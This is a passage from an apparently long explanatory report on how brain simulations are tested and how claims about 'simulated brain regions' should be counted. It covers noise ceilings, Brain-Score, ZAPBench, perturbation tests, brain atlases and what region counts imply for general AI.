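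| Perturbation | Models with the wrong causes for the cells tested | Models that are wrong about cells nobody has silenced |
| Behaviour in a body | Models that cannot control movement | Models whose interface does most of the work |
| Learning over time | Models with fixed synapses or poor learning rules | Models that learn the tested task by a different rule |

Plausible activity is easy to produce by tuning, and both the Blue Brain and Allen Institute teams did some.

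For a held-out test, researchers set some measurements aside before fitting the model and use them only to score it. Calcium signals change slowly, so if the test moments are scattered among the training moments, a model can score well by copying neighbouring values. Testing on a separate stretch of the recording makes this much harder. Using a new kind of stimulus makes the test harder still. Wang's digital twins of mouse visual cortex, trained on natural videos, passed such a test by predicting responses to moving dots.

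In a perturbation test, researchers silence or stimulate the same cells in the model and the animal, then compare the results. This is the first test in the table that checks causes directly. Shiu's fly model passed many such tests, although most of its neurons remain untested. Experiments that replace living tissue with a model also intervene in a brain, but they check only the model's inputs and outputs.

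Connecting a simulated brain to a body can expose errors that comparing it with a recording would not. If the simulated animal turns too far, it sees something different, and the mistake affects everything it does next. But a trained interface between brain and body can hide such mistakes, as happened when a fly's body walked under the control of a worm's connectome, so this test also needs a comparison with scrambled wiring.

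To test learning, researchers would give the model and the animal the same experience over hours or days and compare how their responses change. Most large models have fixed synapses, so they would fail. This is the most relevant of the six tests for general AI.

### Success criteria for a whole brain

Sandberg and Bostrom drew up their 2008 criteria for whole brains.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
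|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at a chosen size, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of one brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and parts list combined, so that every component has an entry |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as waking or slow-wave sleep |
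| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The species' full range of behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like that of one particular brain than of any other |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, such as a normal human job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have |
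| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The continuation of the original person |

The first three entries are datasets, and Sandberg and Bostrom don't count them as successful emulations. Level 3 requires the model's small-scale causes to be broadly correct, but the visible sign of this is plausible activity, the weakest test in the first table. Convincing slow waves are therefore not enough to show that a network belongs at level 3.

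At level 5, the emulation keeps most of the original's memories and skills. The owner of a copied pet should be able to recognise the animal. Level 6a could in the extreme case include a personalised Turing test, which the emulation passes if people who know someone cannot tell that person's answers from the emulation's. A language model might fill some social roles without meeting any of the lower criteria, so success at 6a is not by itself evidence of emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly set level 6 aside because its criteria are poorly understood and hard to test.

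Zanichelli and colleagues took a different approach in 2025 and described how a model is built. They use seven scales:

| Feature | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or artificial | A complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Coverage | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | None | Full, with connections that grow and disappear |
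| Neurons | Artificial units that don't spike | Multi-compartment neurons |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback |
| Time | None, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds or finer |

A model that reaches a set minimum on these scales counts as a "minimal brain emulation". The minimum is below the top of at least some scales, and the web edition of the report leaves plasticity out of the minimum.

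Faithfulness to biological data is measured separately from whether a model meets the minimum, and a model can achieve either without the other. A model with a verified connectome and several types of neuron may predict activity badly because its cell properties are wrong. A digital twin may predict activity very well even though its neurons aren't connected to one another. Anyone who claims to have emulated a brain needs both kinds of evidence.

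Zanichelli's team also rated existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all ten, and some features were missing from every model. The team lists the lack of standard evaluation criteria as one of the field's three main challenges, and calls for tests that include embodied behaviour and controlled perturbations.

### Correcting a score for noise

A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same image, so even a perfect model of its average response cannot match a recording exactly. The noise ceiling is the highest score such a model could reach. Researchers often divide the raw score by it. For example, if a model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.45 and the ceiling is 0.60:

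$$\frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75, \qquad 0.75^2 \approx 0.56$$

The corrected correlation is 0.75. Squaring it shows that the model accounts for 56 percent of the explainable variance, which is the variation that is not noise. The other 44 percent is predictable in principle, but this model does not predict it.

Researchers estimate the ceiling by repeating stimuli. Suppose each response is a fixed signal plus independent noise. If the responses to two repeats correlate at $\rho$, a perfect model correlates with a single response at $\sqrt{\rho}$. A ceiling of 0.60 therefore means the repeats correlate at 0.36. Averaging ten repeats removes much of the noise and raises the ceiling to about 0.92. The same model would then have a raw score of about 0.69, but its corrected score would still be 0.75. Without a ceiling, a reader can't tell whether a higher raw score comes from a better model or from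 cleaner data.

The correction can also mislead. If the researchers underestimate the ceiling as 0.50, the corrected correlation rises to 0.90, and the model seems to explain 81 percent of the variance. When the ceiling is low, a small error in it changes the corrected score a lot. The method also treats everything that changes between repeats as noise, although some of that variation may come from running or alertness. A model that receives information about these, as Wang's does, could in principle score above a ceiling calculated from repeated images.

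### Brain-Score and ZAPBench

Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, ranks artificial networks by how closely they match the primate visual system. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) describes its main parts. Separate scores measure how well a network's features predict neural activity in V1, V2, V4 and IT, the areas of the ventral stream, and a neural score summarises them. A behavioural score measures how well the network's answers match people's in object recognition, and an overall average combines the neural and behavioural scores.

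The average can hide a mismatch in one area, so the separate scores are more useful to someone modelling a single region. The ranking also depends on how researchers compare the network with the brain. The standard method is linear regression, the fitting step Yamins's team used, which can combine the network's features in any proportion.

*Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) shows how much this choice matters. It compares AlexNet, an early object-recognition network, with three visual pathways in the human brain, and reports the scores as correlations.

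| Pathway | Linear regression, trained | Linear regression, untrained | Stricter method, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral | 0.180 | 0.091 | 0.187 |
| Lateral | 0.179 | 0.096 | 0.047 |
| Dorsal | 0.232 | 0.120 | 0.058 |

Under linear regression, AlexNet seems to match the dorsal pathway best. A stricter method, which limits how freely the features can mix, shows a good match only in the ventral pathway, where object recognition is thought to happen. An untrained AlexNet still gets half of each linear regression score.

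In 2014 tests by Yamins's team, better vision software was also a better model of the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) cites recent evidence that this no longer reliably holds. It suggests that the newest networks may be improving by methods the brain does not use.

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) tests something more like simulation, because models have to predict how a brain's activity will continue. Its data come from a recording of 71,721 neurons across the brain of a larval zebrafish, lasting about two hours. The fish could move its tail but not its head, and the scene responded to its swimming. The recording covered nine conditions, including flashes, moving dots and darkness.

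A model receives either 4 or 256 time steps of activity, each lasting 0.9 seconds, and predicts the next 32, or about half a minute. For eight conditions, the team used 70 percent of the data for training, 10 percent for choosing between models and 20 percent for testing. They kept the ninth out of training completely, as a test under new stimuli. The score is the mean absolute error at each step $h$ into the future:

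$$\text{MAE}_h = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\hat A^{\,t}_{h,n} - A^{\,t}_{h,n}\right|$$

Here $A$ is the recorded activity of neuron $n$, $\hat A$ is the prediction, $N$ is the number of neurons and $T$ is the set of starting times. A lower score is better. The team compared every model with two simple baselines. One predicts that a neuron will stay at its recent average, and the other predicts its average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the stimulus.

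Most models beat these baselines overall, but with the short input, only 53 of 120 runs beat the stimulus baseline 32 steps ahead. A network that processed the original 3D video did best with the short input. With the long input, several models performed about equally well, including one that predicted each neuron's activity from only that neuron's past activity. That model does not include any influence of one neuron on another, so a good ZAPBench score is not evidence that a model represents the circuit correctly.

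*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes ERA, a Google system that has since produced better predictors by having a language model repeatedly rewrite a program to improve its score. With the short input, one of its programs beat the video network at every step except the first, where a second program did best. Each program trained in less than two hours on a single modest GPU, while the video network needed 36 hours on 16 much faster ones. Both programs used information from other neurons effectively, which had been difficult for earlier models.

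ERA also produced a model that contains a Hodgkin-Huxley equation for each neuron. It was competitive with the simpler forecasting methods but did not beat the video network. A separate network adjusts the neurons' outputs, rather than signals sent between them through synapses, so the model isn't an emulation of the circuit despite its biological equations.

The team has no noise ceiling for ZAPBench, so nobody knows the lowest possible error. An unrealistic forecast can also have a lower mean absolute error than a realistic one. Suppose a neuron's activity is 1 in a random 10 percent of time steps and 0 in the rest. A forecast of constant silence has an average error of 0.10. A forecast with bursts at the right rate but at unrelated times has an error of 0.18, although it looks much more like the neuron's activity. Lueckmann and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest adding measures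 of how realistic the predicted activity is.

### How a wrong model passes

Suppose researchers record two neurons, A and B, in 100 short time windows. Both fire in 16 windows, A fires alone in 4, B fires alone in 4, and neither fires in the other 76. Two different circuits would produce these numbers on average:

- **A drives B.** A fires in 20 windows. B fires in 80 percent of those and in 5 percent of the windows in which A is silent.
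- **C drives both.** An unrecorded neuron, C, fires in 25 windows. In each of those, A and B each have an 80 percent chance of firing, independently of each other. They never fire without C.

| | A drives B | C drives both |
|---|---|---|
| Windows with both firing | 16 | 16 |
| Windows with only A firing | 4 | 4 |
| Windows with only B firing | 4 | 4 |
| Windows with B firing after researchers silence A | 5 | 20 |

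More recordings of the same kind, including held-out data, cannot distinguish the two models, because both predict exactly the same patterns. Researchers can distinguish them by silencing A. If the number of windows in which B fires then drops from 20 to 5, the second model is wrong. A might still act on B through a fourth neuron, and researchers would have to silence that neuron to find out.

Models of larger systems can also predict activity without having the right connections. Jan-Matthis Lueckmann, Viren Jain and Michał Januszewski used ERA's search method on a simulated zebrafish whose circuit they knew. According to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, an unrestricted search found models that predicted activity through statistical shortcuts. When the researchers also supplied wiring diagrams, the search recovered the real causal connections. This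 is good evidence that a connectome can help exclude wrong models, although a simulated fish has none of the unmeasured chemistry of a living one.

Even a model with the right wiring can have the wrong parameter values. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed this in 2004 with a small circuit that controls stomach muscles in lobsters and crabs. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model, each with a different combination of cell properties and synaptic strengths. Hundreds of thousands produced a rhythm within the range measured in real animals, and some of these had very different parameters from one another. A modeller who finds one set of parameters that works may therefore not have found the set that a particular animal uses.

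This could make it easier to build a generic copy of a species' brain, because real animals also differ and the modeller may need only one of many workable sets. Copying an individual is harder. Two versions with the same normal rhythm could respond differently to a drug that blocks one ion channel, so matching the rhythm is not enough.

Perturbation tests also need careful interpretation, as Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers designed the chip, so its workings were already known. Jonas and Kording ran three video games on it and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Some transistors were essential for one game but not the other two.

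These transistors perform simple operations that happen to matter for that game, but a neuroscientist who found such a result in a brain might conclude that they were the "Donkey Kong" cells. Other analyses found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the picture, though they had no special role in displaying it. The methods revealed real patterns, but those patterns did not show how the chip was designed.

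The result casts more doubt on borrowing the brain's methods than on copying the brain. The simulated chip ran the games correctly because it had the right wiring and every transistor followed a known rule. Jonas and Kording had difficulty explaining how the chip worked. But neuroscientists don't yet have equally good rules for neurons, which vary much more than transistors do.

### Comparing a model with a second brain

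Brain-Score ranks networks but has no pass mark. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that, to pass, a model should differ from a brain no more than brains differ from each other. A model of a whole organism must meet this standard for both behaviour and internal activity, while a model of one region can be tested on that region's activity alone.

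Let $X_i$ be the responses recorded from animal $i$, $X_m$ the model's responses to the same stimuli, and $\mathcal M$ any measure of the distance between two sets of responses. The researchers collect two groups of distances:

$$\Delta_{\text{organism}} = \{\mathcal M(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{\mathcal M(X_m, X_i)\}$$

The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the groups and the model's distances are not systematically larger. Both groups need a correction for noise.

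Feather and colleagues report that the best models already reach about 90 percent of the consistency between animals on common recordings from monkey IT, and nearly 90 percent in mouse visual cortex. The models remain far behind in the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex and also fall short in human hearing and language. A model that accounts for a modest share of the explainable variance may therefore predict the same data almost as well as another animal's brain does.

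One objection is that the test is too easy. If recordings are short or noisy, even two brains will match poorly, and a weak model can reach the same low standard. Feather and colleagues reply that this is a fault of the data, and that researchers should record more neurons and use more stimuli to see whether the match between brains improves. They also want researchers to keep testing a successful model on new datasets, much as a questioner in Turing's original test can keep asking questions.

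Using only a few animals causes another problem. Three animals give only three brain-to-brain distances, if the measure is symmetric, and three model-to-brain distances. Six values can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so a rank-based test cannot produce a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, however bad the model is. Whether the model passes then depends entirely on the second condition. Researchers should report the size of the difference and its uncertainty, as well as whether the model passed.

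Developers may also optimise for the score instead of making their models more like the brain. Feather's team answers that the test isn't tied to one measure, and that the largest past gains came from real advances in AI. But if developers can choose the measure, they can pick the one on which their model does best. AlexNet's scores for the three visual pathways show how much that choice could matter. Researchers could reduce this risk by choosing several measures before they see the results.

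Höfling and colleagues found a more specific weakness when they compared 47 vision networks with fMRI scans of ten people who watched three-second videos. Under linear regression, the best networks matched or beat the brain-to-brain score in almost every visual area, even when their designs and training were very different. A second measure, which compares how similar a brain area's responses are for each pair of videos, did not saturate in the same way, but it also left several networks tied in most areas.

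They therefore added a test of relationships between areas. For example, one person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well and higher visual areas less well. This pattern is stable across people, so a network layer that truly resembles V1 should show it too. Every network matched these patterns less closely than people matched each other. The V-JEPA 2 video networks had the highest overall scores for individual areas but matched most of the patterns poorly. This is a reason to treat them as good tools for predicting brain activity but to be cautious about calling them models of how vision works.

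Even this stricter version only compares responses and doesn't test what happens when someone silences a cell. The two models of A and B predict recordings equally well but make different predictions about the effect of silencing A. They are a counterexample to the argument by Feather's team that a model which reliably predicts a system can also control it. Copying a brain therefore requires the perturbation test as well. Feather and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they aim to find the principles behind intelligent behaviour without reproducing every biological detail.

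### Judging a press claim

A reader who sees a report that somebody has simulated a brain or a region can check the following:

- **Coverage.** Find out which cells the model includes, and how much of the wiring and cell properties came from measurements. A neuron count alone is not enough.
- **Test data.** Check that the team kept the test data separate from the data they used to build and tune the model.
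- **Baseline.** Compare the score with that of a trivial method, such as always giving the commonest answer.
- **Ceiling.** Look for the raw score, the noise ceiling and, if possible, the match between two animals.
- **Interventions.** See whether anyone silenced or stimulated the same cells in a living animal, and whether the model made its prediction first.
- **Interface.** If the model moves a body, look for a comparison with scrambled wiring. A video is not a substitute.
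- **Learning.** Check whether the synapses change, and whether the model has learned anything that its designers did not build in.
- **Replication.** Check that other researchers can run the complete system, including the code between the brain model and its body.

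## Counting simulated regions

The tests described so far apply to one model at a time. It would be simpler to track the whole field with one number, such as how many brain regions researchers have simulated. In the best-known count, Ray Kurzweil (2006) said that about two dozen regions had "very detailed models and simulations", including 15 in the auditory cortex. He added that the auditory simulation's results on hearing tests were very similar to people's.

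### Kurzweil's two dozen

The 15 regions come from the work of Lloyd Watts, an engineer who founded the company Audience to build machines that hear like people. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil credited Watts and spoke of "about fifteen regions of the human auditory system". In 2006 he said "auditory cortex" instead. Kurzweil (2007) showed a diagram of 12 regions of the auditory cortex.

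Simulating the auditory system is a very different claim from simulating the auditory cortex, because the system includes several earlier stages of processing. The cochlea, in the inner ear, separates a sound into frequencies. The signal then passes through several groups of cells in the brainstem and through the thalamus before it reaches the cortex.

*Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience* (Watts, 2007) lists what Watts had running by 2002. He had a real-time model of the cochlea and programs that measured the small differences in timing and loudness between the two ears, which listeners use to locate a sound. Two parts of the superior olive, a brainstem structure, measure these differences in the brain. He also had correlograms, which reveal repeating patterns in a sound, and a program that identified several pitches at once.

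None of this required a model of the cortex. Watts (2012), in *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway*, says that by 2003 neuroscientists understood the processing in the cochlea and auditory brainstem well enough for him to model it. He dates comparable knowledge of the cortical regions to about 2011. Kurzweil's 2002 wording was therefore the accurate one. At least one of the parts, the cochlea, isn't in the brain. Watts expected a realistic model of the full pathway only between 2015 and 2020.

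The model also reproduced what each stage does to a signal, without simulating individual neurons. Eight auditory neuroscientists helped with the underlying study, and Watts's team checked each component with the people who had done the original research. That is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it doesn't test the model on held-out data. Kurzweil's example of a successful hearing test is that the model could pick out one voice coming from a particular place, but a program with quite different internal workings from the brain's could also do this.

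Audience turned the work into a phone chip that removes background noise. Slides by Watts (2008), also titled *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience*, report a test in which the chip improved ratings of call quality in noise. The chip uses ordinary digital numbers instead of spikes, and it rebuilds the sound at the end, which the brain never does. It is a good example of borrowing from the brain but weak evidence that anyone had copied 15 regions. The slides also list Kurzweil among the company's investors and advisers, so he was connected to the project he was praising.

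That leaves about nine other regions. One is the cerebellum. Kurzweil conceded in 2007 that its simulation had far fewer neurons than a real cerebellum. He was probably referring to a model by Javier Medina, Michael Mauk and colleagues at the University of Texas, which had just over 10,000 neurons. It learned and unlearned the eyeblink response, and removing parts of it had effects like those of cerebellar damage in rabbits. This is better evidence than Kurzweil gives for the auditory model. Yet the cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons, adds only one region to his total, while the auditory system adds 15.

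Two dozen is also hard to interpret without a total. In 2002, Kurzweil said the brain has hundreds of regions. Eliasmith, who built Spaun, puts the number at about 1,000, and Watts's slides give it as "thousands". Two dozen would be 8 percent of 300 regions, 2.4 percent of 1,000 or 1.2 percent of 2,000.

### How the atlas changes the total

Anatomists disagree about how many regions the brain has because they draw boundaries using different evidence. Korbinian Brodmann mapped the cortex in the early twentieth century using the arrangement of cells he saw under a microscope. He numbered his areas from 1 to 52, but not every number appears on his human map. He defined area 14 in a monkey and argued that people had no equivalent, though later anatomists found one.

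Matthew Glasser and colleagues made their 2016 map from brain scans of 210 healthy young adults, drawing a boundary wherever the cortex changed sharply in thickness, connections, function or myelin, the fatty insulation around axons. According to *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex*, this gave 180 areas per hemisphere, 83 that earlier researchers had described and 97 new ones. Someone who had already simulated the whole cortex could have switched to this map and claimed 97 more areas per hemisphere without changing the simulation.

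There are many maps besides these two. *Understanding the impact of preprocessing pipelines on neuroimaging cortical surface analyses* compares three commonly used atlases, and *Heritability and cross-species comparisons of human cortical functional organization asymmetry* uses another human atlas and a macaque atlas. For the mouse, *A guide to the BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network data ecosystem* describes the Allen Institute's atlas, and *A mouse brain stereotaxic topographic atlas with isotropic 1-μm resolution* introduces a finer one.

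| Atlas | Animal | Cortical areas |
|---|---|---|
| DKT | Human | 31 per hemisphere |
| Desikan-Killiany | Human | 34 per hemisphere |
| Destrieux | Human | 74 per hemisphere |
| Glasser | Human | 180 per hemisphere |
| Markov | Macaque | 91 per hemisphere |
| Allen, version 3 | Mouse | 43 |
| STAM | Mouse | 185 at the finest level |

A complete simulation of one human hemisphere's cortex would count as between 31 and 180 areas, depending on the map. On the finest maps, the mouse has a higher count than the human, mostly because anatomists divided its tissue more finely.

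Totals for the whole mouse brain also vary. *Mesoscale microscopy and image analysis tools for understanding the brain* gives 658 regions for the Allen atlas, but that figure includes bundles of nerve fibres and the fluid-filled ventricles. *An extended and improved CCFv3 annotation and Nissl atlas* (Piluso, Verasztó and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same atlas doesn't fully cover the cerebellum, the medulla or the main olfactory bulb. *DeMBA* notes that the atlas's 2022 edition marks more regions than the 2017 edition, especially in the hippocampus and olfactory bulb. Anyone reporting a count therefore needs to name the edition as well as the atlas.

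The 86 regions in the Fugaku simulation of the mouse cortex are probably the Allen atlas's 43 cortical areas, each counted once on the left and once on the right. This is an inference from the numbers, but it fits a simulation that covers the whole cortex and takes its connection plan from Allen data.

*Multiregion neuronal activity* argues that researchers need a common set of regions to combine results from different studies, and reports that rodent studies increasingly use a shared atlas. A shared atlas would make counts of simulated regions comparable, but researchers would still have to decide how finely to divide the brain, because an area that is the right size for comparing recordings may be too coarse for building a model.

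### A scoreboard of five models

The threshold for calling a region "simulated" changes the total as much as the atlas does. The table illustrates this with five of the models described earlier, counting each in three units: large structures, such as the neocortex or cerebellum; areas within those structures; and areas with left and right counted separately. The cerebellum counts as a single area, and the counts for Fugaku use the Allen atlas.

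| Model | Structures | Areas | Areas, left and right separately | Runs at full size | Predicts held-out data | Survives perturbation or replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku mouse cortex | 1 | 43 | 86 | Yes | No reported test | No reported test |
| Human-sized cerebellum on the K computer | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Wang's digital twin of mouse visual cortex | 1 | 6 | 6 | No | Yes | No |
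| Blue Brain's larger rat cortex model | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | Partly | Yes |
| Herreros's cerebellar device for rats | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | No | Yes |

"Full size" here means about as many neurons as the real region has. Adding up the columns would count the cortex three times and the cerebellum twice, so the next table counts each region once and ignores differences between species.

| Threshold | Structures | Areas | Areas, left and right separately |
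|---|---|---|---|
| Runs at full size | 2 | 44 | 88 |
| Predicts held-out data | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Survives perturbation or replacement | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same five models can be counted as 88 simulated regions or none, depending on the criteria. Most of the difference comes from the Fugaku model, which accounts for 86 of the regions and has no reported biological test. The other large model, a cerebellum simulated on the K computer, cannot learn.

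Some entries are debatable. Blue Brain's team recreated five laboratory experiments and used two for calibration, so the other three might count as held-out data. That would raise the second row to seven areas. The last column counts Herreros's device as a simulated cerebellum, which is generous because the device restored one learned blink in an anaesthetised rat, using a single number that changed with learning. A stricter standard would leave one area in the third row.

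The count also depends on which species it includes. If it is limited to human tissue, the K computer's cerebellum is the only one of the five left, and it passes only the first threshold.

Adding a sixth model, Fudan University's human-scale simulation, would make the first threshold useless. The simulation runs every human region at full size, measured by neuron count. Its cortex alone would add 62, 148 or 360 areas, depending on whether one uses the DKT, Destrieux or Glasser atlas. A count based on size has therefore already reached its maximum for the human brain, and it can't reflect later improvements in the simulated biology.

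Shiu's fly model has one of the best records in perturbation tests, but it can't be included on the scoreboard because a fly has neither a neocortex nor a cerebellum. Including it would require adding an insect atlas and then deciding how much a fly region should count.

### Counting neurons or connections instead

Measuring the share of the brain's neurons that a model includes avoids arguments about boundaries. But neurons are spread very unevenly, and by the usual estimates the human cerebellum has about 80 percent of them. The K computer's cerebellum model, with 68 billion neurons, would therefore count as 79 percent of a human brain. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so Fugaku's complete mouse cortex would count as only about 13 percent of a mouse brain.

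The cerebellum dominates this measure, but a few people are born without one and survive. In 2014, doctors in China described one such person, a 24-year-old woman who could walk and speak, although she had learned both late and was still unsteady. Her case shows that a region's share of neurons is a poor guide to its share of abilities. The cerebellum still matters, since her movement suffered and other parts of her brain had her whole childhood to compensate. Weighting regions by mass would give almost the opposite answer, because the cerebellum is only about a tenth of the brain by weight.

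Counting the connections between regions is a better idea for anyone interested in general AI, which needs regions that work together. With $n$ regions, the number of possible one-way connections is:

$$n(n-1)$$

The 43 areas of the Allen atlas could have 1,806 one-way connections within one hemisphere. A project that simulates ten of those areas separately has covered 23 percent of the areas and none of the connections. If it connects each of the ten to all the others, it has covered 90 connections, or 5 percent. Spaun's 20 areas are 2 percent of the 1,000 areas that Eliasmith counts, but they allow only 380 of 999,000 possible connections, or 0.04 percent. Not every possible connection exists in a real brain, so a fair score would count only those on an anatomical map.

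Only Fugaku's model would score above zero on the scoreboard for connections between areas. Wang's twin covers six visual areas, but its neurons don't send signals to one another. Connections between areas matter even when simulating a single area, since the changes Rimehaug's team made to improve the Allen Institute's model of primary visual cortex included feedback from other areas.

However, connections are as easy to fake as regions. Modellers generated most of the synapses in the Fugaku simulation from rules. A stricter count would include a connection only if silencing one simulated area changes the other as it does in an animal. No reported test shows that any connection in the Fugaku simulation meets this standard.

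### Roadmaps, extrapolations and charts

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in Tokyo measures progress by stages of work. The University of Tokyo's 2021 press release *脳を参考としてヒトのような汎用人工知能を開発する方法論を標準化* sets out the initiative's roadmap. Designers first describe the anatomy of the whole brain and propose a function for each part. Programmers then build a first version of the complete system. Next, they merge modules from different projects and tune the result, improving the performance measures until the system has the abilities expected of general AI.

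This gives separate numbers for how much of the brain has an anatomical description, a proposed function, and running software. All three refer to the same map, which is an advantage over Kurzweil's count. But the first two measure documents, so a region with a badly wrong diagram counts as finished until somebody checks the diagram against the brain. The first stage is also far from complete. *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain* (Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa, 2024) says that covering every region will require software that automatically extracts the anatomy from published papers, and proposes a plan for developing it.

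Hans Moravec, a roboticist, tried in 1998 to get from one region to the whole brain by multiplication. He chose the retina, which develops as an outgrowth of the brain and whose function engineers can imitate. He reckoned that it detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

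$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9, \qquad 10^9 \times 10^5 = 10^{14}$$

Moravec estimated that a computer would need $10^{14}$ instructions per second to match a human brain. Watts used $10^{16}$ operations in his 2008 slides, and the 2025 brain emulation report gives $10^{19}$ for a simulation with simple neurons. Moravec's figure is lower mainly because he based it on a program that does the retina's job without simulating neurons. He assumed that an equally efficient program could replace every other part of the brain, but nobody has found one for most parts.

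His number also doesn't measure how many substitutes exist. Schons's estimate of 20,000 GPUs for $10^{19}$ operations implies about $5\times10^{14}$ per GPU, which by Moravec's estimate is already fast enough for a brain. Engineers still lack the software, which the calculation doesn't account for.

Other writers match AI products to brain regions by function alone. Thompson (2021), in *AI + the human brain*, pairs the occipital lobe with image systems such as CLIP, the temporal lobe with speech software and the cerebellum with robots from Boston Dynamics. Battery icons show the progress made on each. GPT-3 appears under both the frontal lobe, for making decisions, and the parietal lobe, for reading. Thompson calls the progress marks a "best guess", offers the chart for interest only, and has since marked it as out of date. A 2025 survey of AI agents by Bang Liu and colleagues has a similar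 but more careful chart that groups abilities by brain region and grades how far AI research has developed each.

Such charts can be useful lists of abilities that AI has or lacks. They don't show how many brain regions have been simulated, because a robot that keeps its balance may have nothing in common with a cerebellum except the task. Removing the brain regions from the chart wouldn't change the grades. Thompson's page cites stronger evidence in one case, a 2020 study in which Schrimpf and colleagues used language models to predict recordings from people's brains. GPT2-xl came close to the maximum possible score on some datasets. But untrained networks also matched the recordings well, so part of that score doesn't depend on what the model had learned about language.

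The same page quotes an argument by Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, that casts doubt on counting cortical regions at all. He says that young children who have half their brain removed to treat severe epilepsy can grow up to be fairly capable adults, with the usual regions packed into the remaining half. He also describes an experiment that redirected visual input to a ferret's auditory cortex, where neurons began to respond like visual ones. Sutskever concludes that the cortex is very uniform and that one large, uniform network may be all an engineer needs.

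If he is right, there are far fewer separate problems to solve than there are cortical areas. A program that learned as the cortex does might form its own areas. The argument doesn't extend to the hippocampus, basal ganglia or cerebellum, whose circuits differ from the cortex's and from one another. It also doesn't help someone copying an adult brain, whose areas have already specialised and must be copied as they are.

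### What a usable count must state

A count is usable only if another person could repeat it and get the same total. That person needs to know the species, the atlas and its edition, and the unit, including whether left and right count separately. They also need the threshold for calling a region simulated, how much of each region the model covers, and how many regions the atlas contains. A region covered by several models should be counted once. Separate models of every region would not make a working brain, so the count should include a list of which regions run together in one system.

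In this form, the entry for Fugaku's result would list all 43 cortical areas of the Allen mouse atlas, in both hemispheres, simulated together at full size with about 9 million neurons and no reported comparison with recordings. The entry for Kurzweil's 15 regions would list a working model of the cochlea and several stages of the auditory brainstem, simulated as signal processing and checked by experts, with no published score on held-out data.

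## Judging what the count says about general AI

Suppose two people agree on the atlas, the threshold and the list of models, and both arrive at 24 simulated regions. They still don't know how close anyone is to general AI. To get from the number to that conclusion, they have to accept five premises:

1. General intelligence comes from brain regions working together, so a complete set of working regions would have it.
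2. Each model in the count does the work of its region.
3. Every region contributes equally.
4. The regions still to be simulated are no harder than the finished ones.
5. Finished regions are easy to join.

A fraction such as "24 out of 300" measures progress towards general AI only if all five are roughly true.

### Testing the premises

Few neuroscientists would deny that intelligence comes from regions working together. People use many regions at once to see, remember, plan and speak, and cutting the fibres between two regions can remove an ability even when both survive. But intelligence also depends on experience, which the premise leaves out. A newborn has all the large structures of an adult brain but can do almost no intellectual work. A complete set of simulated regions would therefore need either years of learning, which requires working plasticity, or synapses copied from an adult.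 Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, and synapses averaged over several adults may not preserve what any of them had learned.

Most of the models people count don't perform the functions of the brain regions they simulate. The two largest on the scoreboard, the mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku and the cerebellum simulated on the K computer, passed only the size test.

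Whether regions contribute equally is partly a question of arithmetic. Let $q_i$ be the quality of the model of region $i$, from 0 for no model to 1 for a perfect one. A count is a kind of average, $S$. If the system needs every region, a product, $P$, is a better guide:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i, \qquad P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

If nine of ten necessary parts are finished and the tenth is missing, $S$ is 90 percent and $P$ is zero. Because $P$ is a product, small flaws also compound. If all ten parts are 90 percent right, $S$ is still 90 percent, but $P$ falls to 35 percent.

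Real brains fall between the two. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison kept his language and did well on intelligence tests, but he formed almost no lasting new memories for the rest of his life. His loss would barely lower an average over hundreds of regions, but it would wrongly reduce a product to zero. He could solve a puzzle in front of him but could not have learned a new profession. General AI has to handle unfamiliar tasks, some of which take people months to master, so a missing hippocampus would be a serious shortcoming.

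Differences in difficulty can distort the count even more. Suppose each of 24 regions takes twice as much effort as the one before. The share of the work finished after 20 regions is:

$$\frac{2^{20}-1}{2^{24}-1} = \frac{1{,}048{,}575}{16{,}777{,}215} \approx 6\%$$

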